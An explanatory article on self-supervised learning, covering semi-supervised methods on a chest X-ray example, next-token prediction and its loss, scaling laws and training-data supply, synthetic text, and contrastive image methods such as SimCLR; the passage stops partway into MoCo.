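# Self-supervised learning: how models learn without human labels, and why their behaviour is hard to predict from the training signal

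## What is self-supervised learning, and how does it differ from supervised and semi-supervised learning?

Self-supervised learning trains machine-learning models on data that nobody has labelled. A program hides part of each example, such as a word in a sentence or a patch of a photograph, and the model learns to predict it from the rest, with the hidden part serving as the correct answer. Large language models acquire most of their knowledge this way, and researchers also use the method on images, video, audio and time series, as Balestriero, Ibrahim and colleagues (2023) describe in *A Cookbook of Self-Supervised Learning*.

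A model is a function with adjustable numbers called parameters, often millions or billions of them. In training, the model produces an output from an input, and a formula compares that output with a target, the answer the model should have given. The result is the loss, a number that rises with the error. The training program then adjusts the parameters slightly to lower the loss, and repeats this process many thousands of times. The targets and the loss together make up the training signal. A label is a target that a person attached to an example, such as "pneumonia" on an X-ray.

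Supervised, semi-supervised and self-supervised learning all use this machinery. In *M56*, a course module at Dalhousie University, Rudzicz separates them by the source of the training signal, which is the clearest distinction.

### One set of X-rays, three methods

Suppose a hospital has 10,000 chest X-rays, and a radiologist has had time to read 200 of them and record whether each shows pneumonia. Those 200 form the labelled set, $D_L = \{(x_i, y_i)\}$, where $x_i$ is an image and $y_i$ is its diagnosis. The other 9,800 images form the unlabelled set, $D_U = \{x_j\}$. The hospital wants a model that takes a new X-ray and returns a diagnosis.

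Supervised learning uses only $D_L$. The model predicts a diagnosis for each of the 200 images, and training adjusts its parameters until the predictions match the radiologist's answers. The other 9,800 images go unused. With so few examples, a large network can get all 200 right by relying on irrelevant details that happen to correlate with the diagnosis, such as a marker that one ward puts in the corner of its films, and then fail on the next patient.

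Semi-supervised learning uses both sets for the same diagnosis task. Its loss has two terms:

$$L(\theta) = \frac{1}{|D_L|}\sum_{(x,y)\in D_L} \ell(f_\theta(x),\, y) \;+\; \lambda\,\frac{1}{|D_U|}\sum_{x\in D_U} \ell_u(f_\theta,\, x)$$

Here $f_\theta$ is the model with parameters $\theta$. The first term is the ordinary supervised loss on the 200 read images. The second term provides a training signal from the 9,800 unread images, and $\lambda$ sets its weight. When $\lambda = 0$, the learning is purely supervised.

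Self-supervised learning works in two stages, and the first doesn't use the diagnoses. The program takes all 10,000 images, blanks out a region of each, and trains a network to fill it in. Alternatively, it makes two altered copies of each image and trains the network to give both copies similar outputs. Researchers call such an exercise a pretext task because its real purpose is to teach the network to summarize an image as a vector of perhaps several hundred numbers, known as a representation. In the second stage, the network turns the 200 labelled X-rays into vectors, and a small classifier learns to predict the diagnosis from the vector. The classifier has a few hundred parameters to fit instead of millions, so 200 examples may be enough.

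Medical researchers already do this. *Recent advances and clinical applications of deep learning in medical image analysis* (2021), a review, describes groups that pretrained networks with SimCLR and MoCo, two methods that use altered copies, and then used the networks to classify chest X-rays or find fluid around the lungs. But self-supervised learning may not always be the best choice for a hospital. Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2023), in *Systematic comparison of semi-supervised and self-supervised learning for medical image classification*, compared 13 methods of both kinds on four medical datasets and found that MixMatch, a semi-supervised method, gave the most reliable gains. The comparison took more than 20,000 hours of GPU time and was meant for practitioners with limited compute.

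Pretraining is the first and largest stage of training, and it is usually self-supervised. A downstream task is whatever people later use the pretrained model for, such as diagnosis, which the pretraining loss did not measure. Fine-tuning continues training the pretrained network on a smaller, chosen dataset. The X-ray example instead left the network unchanged and fitted only a classifier on top. Developers of language models call the pretrained network a base model. Post-training is everything they then do to turn it into an assistant or agent, including fine-tuning on demonstrations of good replies and reinforcement learning, which adjusts the model according to scores for its outputs.

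### How semi-supervised learning works

Unlabelled images can improve a diagnosis only if their distribution carries information about it. Semi-supervised methods therefore assume that similar inputs usually share a class. Each X-ray can be treated as a point, with similar images close together. If the pneumonia cases form one dense cluster and the healthy lungs another, the 200 labelled points show which cluster is which, and the 9,800 unlabelled points show where each cluster ends. The boundary between the diagnoses should then run through the sparse region between the clusters. If the clusters reflect something else, such as the make of the scanner, the unlabelled images will shift the boundary to the wrong place.

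Pseudo-labelling is the older way to exploit this; research on semi-supervised learning goes back to the 1960s. The program trains a model on the 200 labelled X-rays, then uses it to estimate the probability of each diagnosis for the other 9,800. If an image's highest probability passes a threshold, say 0.95, the program treats that diagnosis as if a radiologist had given it. It then trains again on the true labels and these pseudo-labels together, and repeats the cycle. More images usually pass the threshold each time.

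A lower threshold adds more pseudo-labels, but more of them are likely to be wrong. In a small demonstration, Rudzicz started with 50 labelled images of handwritten digits and a simple classifier that scored 80.0% on test images. At a threshold of 0.99, the program added only 16 pseudo-labels, all correct, and accuracy rose to 81.9%. At 0.80, it added 852, of which roughly nine in ten were correct, and accuracy rose to 88.6%. The lower threshold worked better in this case, but FixMatch, described below, does best with a high one. Choosing a threshold requires checking it against labelled examples, which the hospital would have to take out of its 200.

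Consistency training, also called consistency regularisation, needs no pseudo-labels. Shifting an X-ray by a few pixels doesn't change whether it shows pneumonia, so the model's prediction shouldn't change either. The program makes two slightly altered copies of an unlabelled X-ray, runs the model on both, and adds the squared difference between the two predictions to the loss. This added loss depends only on whether the predictions agree, so neither has to be right. A boundary that cuts through a dense cloud separates many near-identical images, which produces many disagreements and a high loss, so training tends to push the boundary out towards the gap between clouds.

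Sohn, Berthelot and colleagues (2020), in *FixMatch*, joined the two ideas in one short procedure:

1. Alter an unlabelled image weakly, by a flip or a small shift, and let the model predict its class.
2. If the top probability is at least 0.95, keep that class as a pseudo-label. Otherwise the image contributes nothing in this round.
3. Alter the same image strongly, with distorted colours and a square cut out of it.
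4. Train the model to give the pseudo-label for the strongly altered copy.

In symbols, the unlabelled term of the loss is

$$\frac{1}{|U|}\sum_{x \in U_\tau} H\big(\hat q(x),\; f_\theta(\mathcal{A}(x))\big)$$

where $U$ is the batch of unlabelled images in one training step, $U_\tau$ the part of it whose top probability reaches the threshold $\tau$, $\hat q(x)$ the class that the model favours for the weakly altered image, $\mathcal{A}(x)$ the strongly altered image, and $H$ the cross-entropy, a standard measure of the distance between a prediction and a target. Each training step used 64 labelled images and seven times as many unlabelled ones. Early in training few predictions reach 0.95, so the second term starts near zero and grows as the model improves, without anyone having to schedule it. The ingredients were not new. *DoubleMatch* (2022), a later extension, traces the confidence rule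 to a marginally earlier method called UDA.

On CIFAR-10, a benchmark of small photographs in ten classes, FixMatch, which combines pseudo-labelling and consistency, got 5.1% of test images wrong with 250 labels in all. Pseudo-labelling alone got 49.8% wrong, and a plain consistency method got 54.3% wrong. The gap between weak and strong alteration was essential. When Sohn and colleagues used weak alterations in both places, accuracy peaked at 45% and then collapsed to 12%, close to guessing.

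Alterations that suit photographs may not suit X-rays, though. The standard weak alteration includes a mirror flip, and a flipped chest X-ray shows the heart on the wrong side, which would be an abnormality in a real patient.

A more basic weakness is that the model produces some of its own targets. Suppose films from the portable scanner look hazy, and the first model mistakes the haze for pneumonia, assigning it a probability of 0.97. The next round trains on those films labelled as pneumonia, which raises the probability the model assigns to pneumonia in the next hazy film. Training on incorrect predictions makes the model more confident in them and harder to correct, which Arazo, Ortego and colleagues (2019) call confirmation bias in *Pseudo-Labeling and Confirmation Bias in Deep Semi-Supervised Learning*. A high threshold doesn't filter out these errors, because the model makes them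 with high confidence.

Scarce labels make this problem worse. If every image counts equally, pseudo-labels in the hospital's case can outweigh true labels by up to 49 to 1, and a random batch of 100 images contains about two that a radiologist has read. Arazo and colleagues tried two remedies. The first was to train the model on blends of pairs of images and their labels, which makes its predictions less confident. With 4,000 labels on CIFAR-10, this cut the error from 11.4% to 7.2%. With 500 labels, blending alone left the error at 32.1%, so they also had to guarantee a minimum number of truly labelled images in every batch. *Active Self-Semi-Supervised Learning for Few Labeled Samples* (2022) suggests that most of the damage may happen early in training, when the pseudo-labels are least accurate.

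Results also depend on which examples are labelled. Given one labelled image per class, FixMatch reached a median accuracy of 78% on CIFAR-10 when the ten images were typical of their classes. When they were outliers, training failed completely and accuracy stayed at 10%. A hospital would face a similar problem if the 200 films its radiologist labelled were the least typical ones.

Most of these methods date from when researchers trained each network from scratch, and pretraining has since changed the comparison. Zhang, Mai and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Semi-Supervised Learning in the Era of Foundation Models*, started with networks already trained on very large image collections. Their six datasets included 36,825 medical images in five classes, with as few as 40 labels per class, or 200 in total. Averaged over all their settings, fine-tuning on the labelled images alone often matched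 FixMatch and its relatives, which also used the unlabelled images. The unlabelled images could still help, because when the team fine-tuned several pretrained networks in several ways and combined their predictions into pseudo-labels, the resulting model beat existing semi-supervised methods on most tasks. It would probably make sense for the hospital to start from a pretrained network, fine-tune it on the 200 labelled images, and only then try pseudo-labels on the rest.

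### Where the borders blur

"Unsupervised learning" is the older and broader term for learning without labels. It includes clustering, which sorts data into groups and has no target to predict. *A Survey on Self-supervised Pre-training for Sequential Transfer Learning in Neural Networks* (2020) reports that researchers long used "unsupervised" and "self-supervised" interchangeably. It reserves "self-supervised" for unsupervised methods that generate labels from the data, which turns the task into a supervised problem. Under that definition, filling in a blanked-out region of an X-ray is both unsupervised and self-supervised, while plain clustering is only unsupervised.

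Some methods are hard to classify. Deep clustering sorts images into groups, trains a network to predict each image's group as though it were a label, and then sorts the images again. Autoencoders, networks that compress an input and reconstruct it, are even harder to classify. Balestriero and colleagues contrast them with self-supervised learning in their introduction, but a few pages later list autoencoder training among the origins of self-supervised learning. They also list MixMatch there, although it needs labelled examples. How such methods are classified matters little as long as one can state where the training target came from.

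Captioned images are a more important border case. CLIP, a model from OpenAI, learned to match pictures with their accompanying text across 400 million pairs from the internet. This is better described as weak supervision, which means training on noisy, easily collected targets that people made for another purpose. People attached the captions to the pictures, and a caption often names what the picture shows. *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (2021), which introduced CLIP, calls the signal supervision in its title, and Zhang and colleagues likewise keep CLIP apart from DINOv2, an image model they class as self-supervised. One can still argue that CLIP is self-supervised, because no one labelled the pictures for it, and text and picture are two parts of the same data, one predicting the other.

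A language model learns to predict the next word in text that people wrote, so its targets also come from human effort. Unlike labels, which people add to describe the data, these words are already part of the text.

### How the method got its name

The idea of self-supervised learning dates back to at least the early 1990s, before it became popular. In *Learning Classification with Unlabeled Data*, de Sa observed that the sight of a cow comes without a label but often comes with a "moo". Her method gave each sense its own classifier and used the output of each as the target for the other, adjusting both to minimize their disagreement. She called such a label "self-supervised". Her test was modest, since both classifiers received recordings of spoken vowels from the same dataset, rather than one receiving images, and she measured accuracy on the training data. The best version classified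 79% correctly, compared with 80% for a related supervised method.

Language researchers took the idea furthest. Ronan Collobert and Jason Weston trained a network on unlabelled text in 2008. In 2013, word2vec learned to predict words from their neighbours, which gave every word in the vocabulary a vector, with related words close together. But a word's vector was the same in every sentence. OpenAI's GPT and Google's BERT, both from 2018, were whole networks pretrained on running text and then fine-tuned for each task. GPT was pretrained to predict the next word, and BERT to fill in masked ones.

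The name became common later, largely through Yann LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Facebook. In 2016 he compared intelligence to a cake, with unsupervised learning as the bulk, supervised learning as the icing and reinforcement learning as the cherry. Synced (2019) reported that in February 2019 he replaced "unsupervised learning" with "self-supervised learning" in the comparison. According to TechTalks' *Self-supervised learning* (2020), he changed the term because the algorithms closely resemble supervised ones and amount to filling in blanks. Meta AI's *Self-supervised learning* (2021), which he wrote with Ishan Misra, calls the old term "ill-defined and misleading" because the method uses far more feedback than supervised learning does.

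He has a point about quantity. The radiologist's work gives the hospital 200 one-word answers, while a single X-ray with a region blanked out gives a model thousands of pixel values to predict. But that feedback only concerns what X-rays look like, and doesn't include labels for which ones show pneumonia.

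## How does a language model learn from text that nobody has labelled?

A language model learns by predicting each next piece of an existing text, so a book of 100,000 words supplies more than 100,000 targets without anyone labelling them.

### One training step

A program called a tokenizer first splits the text into a sequence of tokens from a fixed vocabulary, which developers usually build by byte-pair encoding. They start from single characters, find the adjacent pair that occurs most often in a sample of text, merge it into a new unit, and repeat until the vocabulary is full. Common words end up as one token and rare words as several. *Arcee Trinity Large Technical Report* (2026) describes a vocabulary of 200,000 tokens built from a sample of about 10 billion tokens.

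Take the sentence "The keys to the cabinet are on the table". After reading "The keys to the cabinet", the model computes a score $z_i$ for every token $i$ in its vocabulary, and a standard formula turns the scores into probabilities that add up to 1:

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

Suppose the model gives "are" a probability of 0.5 and "is" 0.2, and the other 199,998 tokens share the rest. The next token in the text is "are". The loss is the negative natural logarithm of the probability on the right token, $-\ln 0.5 = 0.69$. It measures how surprising that token was, in units called nats. A probability of 0.1 on "are" would have given a loss of 2.30 nats, and 0.01 would have given 4.61. An untrained model that spreads its probability evenly over all 200,000 tokens has a loss of 12.2 nats each time. The loss has no upper limit, so a confident mistake can make it very large.

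The training program then works out which way to move the scores. The slope of the loss is $p_i - 1$ for the right token and $p_i$ for every other token. Training therefore pushes the score of "are" up with a strength of 0.5 and the score of "is" down with a strength of 0.2. If "are" had already had a probability of 0.99, almost nothing would change. An algorithm called backpropagation carries these slopes back through the network, layer by layer, to find the slope of the loss for each parameter $\theta$, and the program moves each parameter a little way downhill:

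$$\theta \leftarrow \theta - \eta\,\frac{\partial L}{\partial \theta}$$

The step size $\eta$ is small. *A Language Model from 1913* (2026), which describes a 7.24-billion-parameter model trained on historical text, gives a peak value of 0.0003. Most developers use a version of this rule that adjusts the step size for each parameter.

A real training step covers many passages at once, and the model predicts the token at every position in parallel, using only the tokens to its left. During training it reads the text as written, not its own predictions, so a poor prediction for "are" doesn't spoil the prediction for "on". Its own output becomes its input only later, when people use it to generate text.

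### From one token to a whole text

The probability of a text is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given the ones before it. This is the chain rule:

$$P(x_1, \dots, x_T) = \prod_{t=1}^{T} P(x_t \mid x_1, \dots, x_{t-1})$$

The rule is exact, so a model that predicts next tokens also assigns a probability to every possible text. Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum, and dividing by the number of tokens gives the cross-entropy loss that training reduces:

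$$L(\theta) = -\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} \ln p_\theta(x_t \mid x_1, \dots, x_{t-1})$$

If a model gives the correct tokens of a three-token text probabilities of 0.5, 0.1 and 0.9, the probability of the text is their product, 0.045. The losses on the three tokens are 0.69, 2.30 and 0.11 nats, with an average of 1.03. On average, the model is about as uncertain as if it were choosing evenly among 2.8 tokens at each position. The loss is lowest when the model's probabilities match how often each token follows each context, though a good deal of the model's behaviour does not follow from this.

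Loss per token is only comparable between models that share a tokenizer. *Motif 3* (2026) describes a tokenizer that can merge several words into a single "superword" token, so the same text takes fewer tokens. Each superword covers more text and is usually harder to predict, which raises the loss per token even if the model is just as good.

### Masked prediction and next-token prediction

In BERT's masked prediction, the training program blanks out about 15% of the tokens at random, and the model predicts them from the words on both sides. To fill the blank in "The keys to the ___ are on the table", a GPT-style model can use only "The keys to the", while BERT can also use "are on the table".

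Reading in both directions suits tasks where the whole text is already available, such as sorting reviews or finding names in a contract. But multiplying BERT's probabilities for the blanks doesn't give the probability of the whole text, and the method provides no direct way to write new text. A next-token model writes by drawing a token from its probabilities, adding it to the text and repeating. This is probably the main reason the models behind chat assistants are trained to predict the next token.

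Masked prediction has since returned as a way to generate text. Masked diffusion models learn to fill in passages with anywhere from a few words to all of them missing, and they generate text by filling in the blanks over several rounds. *Scaling Beyond Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) still compares the alternatives against a reference curve from next-token models.

Some developers train models to predict more than one token at a time. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes extra modules that predict tokens further ahead, and *MiMo-V2-Flash Technical Report* (2026) describes using a single small module of this kind during pretraining.

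### What one objective rewards

Next-token prediction never mentions grammar or arithmetic, yet both lower the loss. Five unfinished sentences show how:

- "The keys to the cabinet ___ on the table." The nearest noun is singular, so a model that relied on neighbouring words would favour "is". Finding the real subject shifts probability to "are".
- "The capital of Mongolia is ___." A model that has learned only that a capital city comes next, and spreads its probability over 200 of them, pays 5.3 nats. A model that puts 0.9 on Ulaanbaatar pays about 0.1.
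- "The shop had 340 lamps and sold 127, which left ___." Any number would be grammatical. This exact sum may never have occurred in the training text, and then only something that works like subtraction puts a high probability on 213.
- "The German word for bread is ___." Web pages contain many such pairs, along with whole documents in two languages, so linking the languages pays off.
- "I've told my sister for years that the moon landings were ___." The likeliest next word is "faked". A model that put its probability on "real" would usually pay for it, because the target is what this speaker would say, whether or not it is true.

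These rewards differ greatly in size, because grammar helps to predict nearly every sentence while sums are rare. Raising the probability of one correct answer from 0.1 to 0.9 lowers the loss on that answer by 2.2 nats, but lowers the average loss over a text of 1,000 tokens by only 0.0022. A model can therefore improve a lot at arithmetic with hardly any visible change in its average loss, which makes its abilities harder to forecast from that loss.

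A 400-word page gives a next-token model about 500 targets, using the rule of thumb in *Will we run out of data?* (2024), by Villalobos, Ho and colleagues, that a token is about 0.8 English words. Masked prediction that hides 15% of the tokens gives about 75 targets per pass. A librarian who labels the page "botany" gives a supervised model one target. Our World in Data's *Data points used to train notable artificial intelligence systems* (2026) also counts each token as a separate data point for models that predict the next word.

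The comparison somewhat overstates the page's value, because many of its 500 targets are easy or overlap, and they don't include the label, as with the blanked-out X-rays.

### How the loss falls with scale

Researchers can predict quite accurately how far the average loss will fall before they train a large model. They train many smaller ones, record the losses and fit a formula called a scaling law. The most common form is

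$$L(N, D) = E + \frac{A}{N^{a}} + \frac{B}{D^{b}}$$

where $N$ is the number of parameters, $D$ is the number of training tokens, and the other letters are constants that the researchers fit to the results.

$E$ is the loss that would remain with an infinitely large model and unlimited text. After "She ordered a", one writer continues with "coffee" and another with "taxi", so no amount of training would let a model always predict the next word. The second term is the extra loss from limited model size, and the third is the extra loss from limited text. Both shrink slowly. If $b$ is 0.3, each halving of the third term takes ten times as much text.

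The formula also shows how to divide a fixed budget. The amount of arithmetic in training, known as compute, is roughly proportional to $N \times D$, so a larger model has to make do with less text. With $N \times D$ fixed, the loss is lowest where

$$\frac{aA}{N^{a}} = \frac{bB}{D^{b}}$$

If $a$ and $b$ are about equal, $N$ and $D$ should both grow with the square root of the compute budget. A hundred times the compute then allows ten times the parameters and ten times the text.

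Developers first got different advice from *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan and colleagues, 2020), which fitted power laws without the constant $E$. The survey *Unifying Data, Memory, and Compute Efficiency in LLM training* (2026) gives the exponents as about 0.076 for model size and 0.095 for data. With those exponents, ten times as many parameters cut the loss by about 16% if nothing else limits the model, and ten times as much text cuts it by about 20%. For a fixed amount of compute, the fits favoured training very large models on relatively little text and stopping early.

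Models of the time fit this pattern. According to Epoch AI, a research institute that keeps a database of training runs, GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters and was trained on about 370 billion tokens. DeepMind's Gopher had 280 billion parameters and was trained on 300 billion tokens.

Hoffmann and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, analysed hundreds of runs and found instead that model size and the amount of training text should grow roughly in proportion. They predicted that Gopher's compute would have been better used on a model a quarter of the size with four times as much text. They then trained that model, Chinchilla, and it outperformed Gopher. Chinchilla had 70 billion parameters and was trained on 1.4 trillion tokens, or 20 tokens per parameter, compared with about one for Gopher.

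Many developers now go well past 20 tokens per parameter on purpose. A smaller model costs less each time someone uses it, and that saving can outweigh the extra cost of training it for longer. Llama 3-70B, from 2024, had more than 200 tokens per parameter. Hoffmann and colleagues derived their rule from models that use every parameter for every token, so the ratio is harder to interpret for recent models that use only some of them. DeepSeek-V4-Pro was trained on 33 trillion tokens and has 1.6 trillion parameters, but it uses only 49 billion of them for each token. That comes to about 20 tokens per parameter if all the parameters are counted, or about 670 if only those used for each token are.

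### How much text recent models have read

Technical reports often give the number of pretraining tokens. Epoch AI lists counts up to August 2025, and *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (2026) gives them for two smaller open models of that year. For 2026, the best sources are the developers' own reports, including *Nemotron 3 Super* (2026) and *MiMo-V2.6* (2026).

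| Model | Year | Pretraining tokens | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-235B-A22B | 2025 | 36 trillion | Epoch AI |
| GLM 4.5 | 2025 | 23 trillion | Epoch AI |
| Kimi K2 | 2025 | 16 trillion | Epoch AI |
| SmolLM3 | 2025 | 8 trillion, then 3.2 trillion in later stages | *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* |
| Olmo 3 7B | 2025 | 5.93 trillion, then 0.15 trillion in later stages | *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* |
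| MiMo-V2-Flash | 2026 | 27 trillion | *MiMo-V2-Flash Technical Report* |
| Nemotron 3 Super | 2026 | 25 trillion | *Nemotron 3 Super* |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 2026 | 33 trillion | *DeepSeek-V4* |
| Motif 3 | 2026 | 12.5 trillion | *Motif 3* |
| MiMo-V2.6-Pro | 2026 | 27 trillion in a text stage, 3 trillion in a mixed stage | *MiMo-V2.6* |
| MiMo-V2.6-Flash | 2026 | 26 trillion in a text stage, 22 trillion in a mixed stage | *MiMo-V2.6* |

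The token counts are not strictly comparable. Motif 3's 12.5 trillion tokens would be more than 15 trillion with the other tokenizers its developers tried, and the mixed stages of MiMo-V2.6 include images, video and audio. Some developers do not publish a count. NVIDIA's page for Kimi K3, for example, lists the size of the model's text training data as undisclosed.

*The Holistic Storage of Verb+Up Phrases in Text-based and Audio-based Language Models* (2026) cites an estimate that an average person of college age has encountered about 350 million words. DeepSeek-V4-Pro trained on roughly 75,000 times as much text. The same paper warns that such comparisons may mislead, because people encounter language in a rich setting while a language model gets only the words.

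Epoch AI estimates that language datasets grow by a factor of 3.7 a year, but the published token counts no longer fit that rate. The largest count in the table rose by a third between Qwen3 in April 2025 and MiMo-V2.6-Flash in October 2026, while the trend would have multiplied it by seven. No text stage in the table exceeds Qwen3's 36 trillion tokens. Developers may be running short of text they consider worth using. They may also prefer to use their compute for post-training, and the counts alone are not enough to distinguish these explanations.

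### The supply of human text

Most training text comes from the web, largely through Common Crawl, a non-profit archive. *Selecting Language Models for Social Science* (2026) puts the archive at more than 300 billion pages, probably over 100 trillion tokens, with 3 to 5 billion pages added each month. Much of this text is unusable, so developers remove duplicates, leftover formatting code and unwanted content, and then select for quality. *GLM-5* (2026) describes one filter that was trained partly on labels written by a language model and is used to find useful knowledge in otherwise mediocre pages. Labels can therefore affect which pages are used in self-supervised pretraining, though the prediction targets are still the words on each page.

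Villalobos and colleagues estimated in June 2024 that the stock of usable public text written by people is about 300 trillion tokens, with a 90% interval from 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion. The figure allows for low-quality text and for training on the same text more than once. They gave an 80% chance that language models would start using the whole stock between 2026 and 2032. People still seem to rely on this estimate, since according to Data Stewards, the AI Index Report 2026 cites the same range of years.

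There is reason to be cautious about the team's estimates, because in 2022 the team predicted that high-quality text would run out by 2024. It later raised its estimate of the stock because carefully filtered web pages proved at least as good as books and papers, and models could train on the same text several times without much harm. On the central estimate, even the 48 trillion tokens of MiMo-V2.6-Flash would be less than a sixth of the stock.

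Progress wouldn't stop as soon as the text ran out. In the scaling law, $D$ would stop growing and the third term would stay constant, but a larger model could still shrink the second term. Villalobos and colleagues calculated that with 300 trillion tokens, enlarging the model alone could give gains equivalent to up to another hundredfold increase in compute before levelling off.

### Repeating text

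The simplest way to get more training from a corpus is to train on it again. *Data Repetition Beats Data Scaling in Long-CoT Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) summarises earlier pretraining experiments in which a few passes lowered the loss nearly as much as the same amount of fresh text, after which the benefit of each further pass dropped sharply.

Further repetition can do harm. As *Improving Data-Constrained Scaling with Hyperparameter Transfer and Ensembling* (2026) points out, too many passes cause overfitting. The model fits the particular passages in its corpus so closely that its loss on other text starts to rise. An earlier scaling law for repeated text could not predict this rise, because it treated every new pass as helpful, though less so than the last. *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training* (2026) measured the harm by comparing actual losses with what the Chinchilla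 formula would predict if every repeated token were new. The gap grew faster than the number of passes, and most steeply for large models and small corpora.

Bryant (2026), in *Practical Scaling Laws*, proposes a formula that covers this case. It separates the tokens a model has processed, $T$, from the unique tokens available, $D$:

$$L = E + (L_0 - E)\frac{h}{1+h}, \qquad h = \frac{k_1}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{k_2}{T^{\beta}} + \frac{k_3 N^{\gamma}}{D^{\delta}}$$

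The three parts of $h$ represent a model that is too small, training that is too short, and overfitting. The overfitting part grows with the model and shrinks as unique text increases. The new formula caps the loss at $L_0$, the loss of a model that has learned nothing, such as the 12.2 nats of an even guess over 200,000 tokens. In the older formula, the loss rises without limit as the amount of text approaches zero. The two formulas agree when text is plentiful and the model sees it only once. When text is expensive, the best choice under the new formula is a smaller corpus and more passes.

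Some developers already work under these conditions. The historical model mentioned above trained on about 140 billion tokens, or 2.59 passes over its corpus, and the amount of text written before 1913 is fixed. *Agaram 2.5B* (2026) describes a model built mainly for Tamil, which trained on 50 billion tokens by repeating some of the text in a corpus of 39.39 billion unique tokens.

### Text written by models

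Developers can also have one model write training text for another, usually by rephrasing existing documents. In *Data-efficient pre-training by scaling synthetic megadocs* (2026), a model rewrote each real document as an encyclopaedia article, sometimes many times, and researchers mixed the results with the originals. The rewritten versions averaged 708 tokens and the originals 1,243, so some detail was probably lost. Rephrasing gives the model in training new wordings of the same facts, and therefore new targets, but it can't be expected to add facts that were in neither the document nor the rewriting model.

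The proportion of synthetic text in the training data matters. *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training* (2025) found that a mixture of about 30% rephrased text and 70% Common Crawl worked best across the sizes tested. For text rewritten as questions and answers, the best share fell from about half in small runs towards 30% in larger ones. For textbook-style text written by a model, the best share was often under 5% in small runs and rose with scale.

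Poor synthetic text can make a model worse. Agaram's developers found this with an earlier model, which deteriorated after training on machine-translated Tamil instructions. For Agaram, they used only about 1.5 billion of their 8.8 billion translated tokens. They had less choice with Tamil in Latin letters, as people write it in chat messages. People had written roughly 0.02 billion of the approximately 1.35 billion training tokens of this kind.

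Web crawls also collect synthetic text that developers did not seek out. In *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content*, Visokay, Pan and colleagues (2026) sampled more than 5 million pages from Common Crawl and corrected for the errors of AI detectors. They estimate that about 24% of pages contained text written or edited by AI in August 2026, and that the share has been rising by 8.1 percentage points a year since early 2025. The share was 27.5% on the least-connected sites and 11.6% on the most central ones, so developers can reduce the amount of AI text by choosing sources carefully. Crawls from before 2022 contain very little AI text, but they lack information about later years.

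## How does a model learn from images and video without labels?

A model can learn from images the way it learns from text, by predicting a hidden part from the rest, but this works less well on pixels than on words. Researchers have responded with four main families of methods, three of which compare or predict representations instead of pixels.

### Why pixels are harder than words

A language model can give every token in its vocabulary a probability, but images have no such vocabulary. A patch of 16 by 16 pixels holds 768 colour values, each with 256 possible levels, so the number of possible patches has about 1,850 digits, far too many for a model to list a probability for each. *DINOv3* (Siméoni, Vo and colleagues, 2025) argues that vision is harder than language because its signal is continuous.

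The simplest alternative is to predict one value for each pixel and use the squared error as the loss. Suppose the hidden patch shows grass, and each pixel is equally likely to be dark (0) or bright (1), depending on where the blades fall. Guessing 0 or 1 gives an average squared error of 0.5, while guessing 0.5 gives 0.25. The model therefore learns to predict a grey blur. Much of its loss also comes from details such as the exact position of each blade, which hardly matter for recognising a lawn.

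Researchers first trained networks to solve puzzles, such as working out where one patch of an image lay relative to another, putting shuffled patches back in order, colouring black-and-white photographs, or recognising how a program had transformed an image. Chen, Kornblith and colleagues (2020) warned in *A Simple Framework for Contrastive Learning of Visual Representations* that hand-designed puzzles like these could make the learned representations less general.

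A more successful approach, used in the X-ray example, rewards the network for producing similar outputs for two altered copies of an image, called views. One view might be a crop of the left half and the other a crop of the middle with shifted colours. The network no longer has to predict each blade of grass.

### Collapse

The most direct loss for two views is the squared distance between their representations:

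$$L = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \big\| f_\theta(x_i^{(1)}) - f_\theta(x_i^{(2)}) \big\|^2$$

A network that gives every image the same vector has a loss of zero, the lowest possible, but has learned nothing. Balestriero and LeCun (2025) call this complete collapse in *LeJEPA* and distinguish it from dimensional collapse, in which the representations vary, but only in a few directions. A vector of 256 numbers might then carry only as much information as ten numbers.

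The network can collapse to a constant answer because it produces both sides of the comparison. A language model can't lower its loss by changing the target, because the target is a token already in the text. Semi-supervised consistency training also rewards agreement between two copies, but its labelled examples rule out a constant answer. A method without labels needs another way to prevent collapse.

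### Contrastive learning

SimCLR, the method that Chen and colleagues introduced, prevents collapse by comparing each image with the others in its batch. The program crops every image at random, distorts its colours and blurs it, and does this twice to get two views. A network turns each view into a representation, and a small extra network called the projection head turns that into a vector $z$ of 128 numbers. For two views $i$ and $j$ of the same image, the loss is

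$$\ell_{i,j} = -\ln \frac{e^{\,\mathrm{sim}(z_i, z_j)/\tau}}{\sum_{k \neq i} e^{\,\mathrm{sim}(z_i, z_k)/\tau}}$$

Here sim is the cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for vectors at right angles. The sum runs over all the other views in the batch, and $\tau$ is a constant called the temperature. Chen and colleagues named this loss NT-Xent, but *A Survey on Self-Supervised Representation Learning* (2023) writes it in terms of InfoNCE, the more common name.

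Suppose a view has a similarity of 0.9 with its partner and 0.1 with each of three views of other images, and the temperature is 0.5. Then $e^{0.9/0.5} = 6.05$ and $e^{0.1/0.5} = 1.22$, so the loss is

$$-\ln\frac{6.05}{6.05 + 3 \times 1.22} = -\ln 0.62 = 0.47$$

If the network collapsed, all four similarities would be 1, the fraction would be a quarter, and the loss would rise to $\ln 4 = 1.39$. SimCLR's standard batch has 4,096 images, so each view is compared with 8,190 views of other images, called negatives. A collapsed network would then have a loss of about 9.0.

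This is the same cross-entropy loss that trains a language model, with the views in the batch in place of the vocabulary, and its slopes work the same way. Training pulls the view towards its partner and pushes it away from the negatives, hardest from the ones it most resembles. If one of the three negatives had a similarity of 0.8 instead of 0.1, training would push the view away from it about four times as hard as from each of the others. At a temperature of 0.1, the ratio would be over a thousand. The loss can't distinguish a justified resemblance from a mistaken one, so training also pushes apart two photographs of the same breed of dog.

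Large batches need a lot of memory. MoCo, from 2019, instead stores representations from earlier batches and uses them as negatives.

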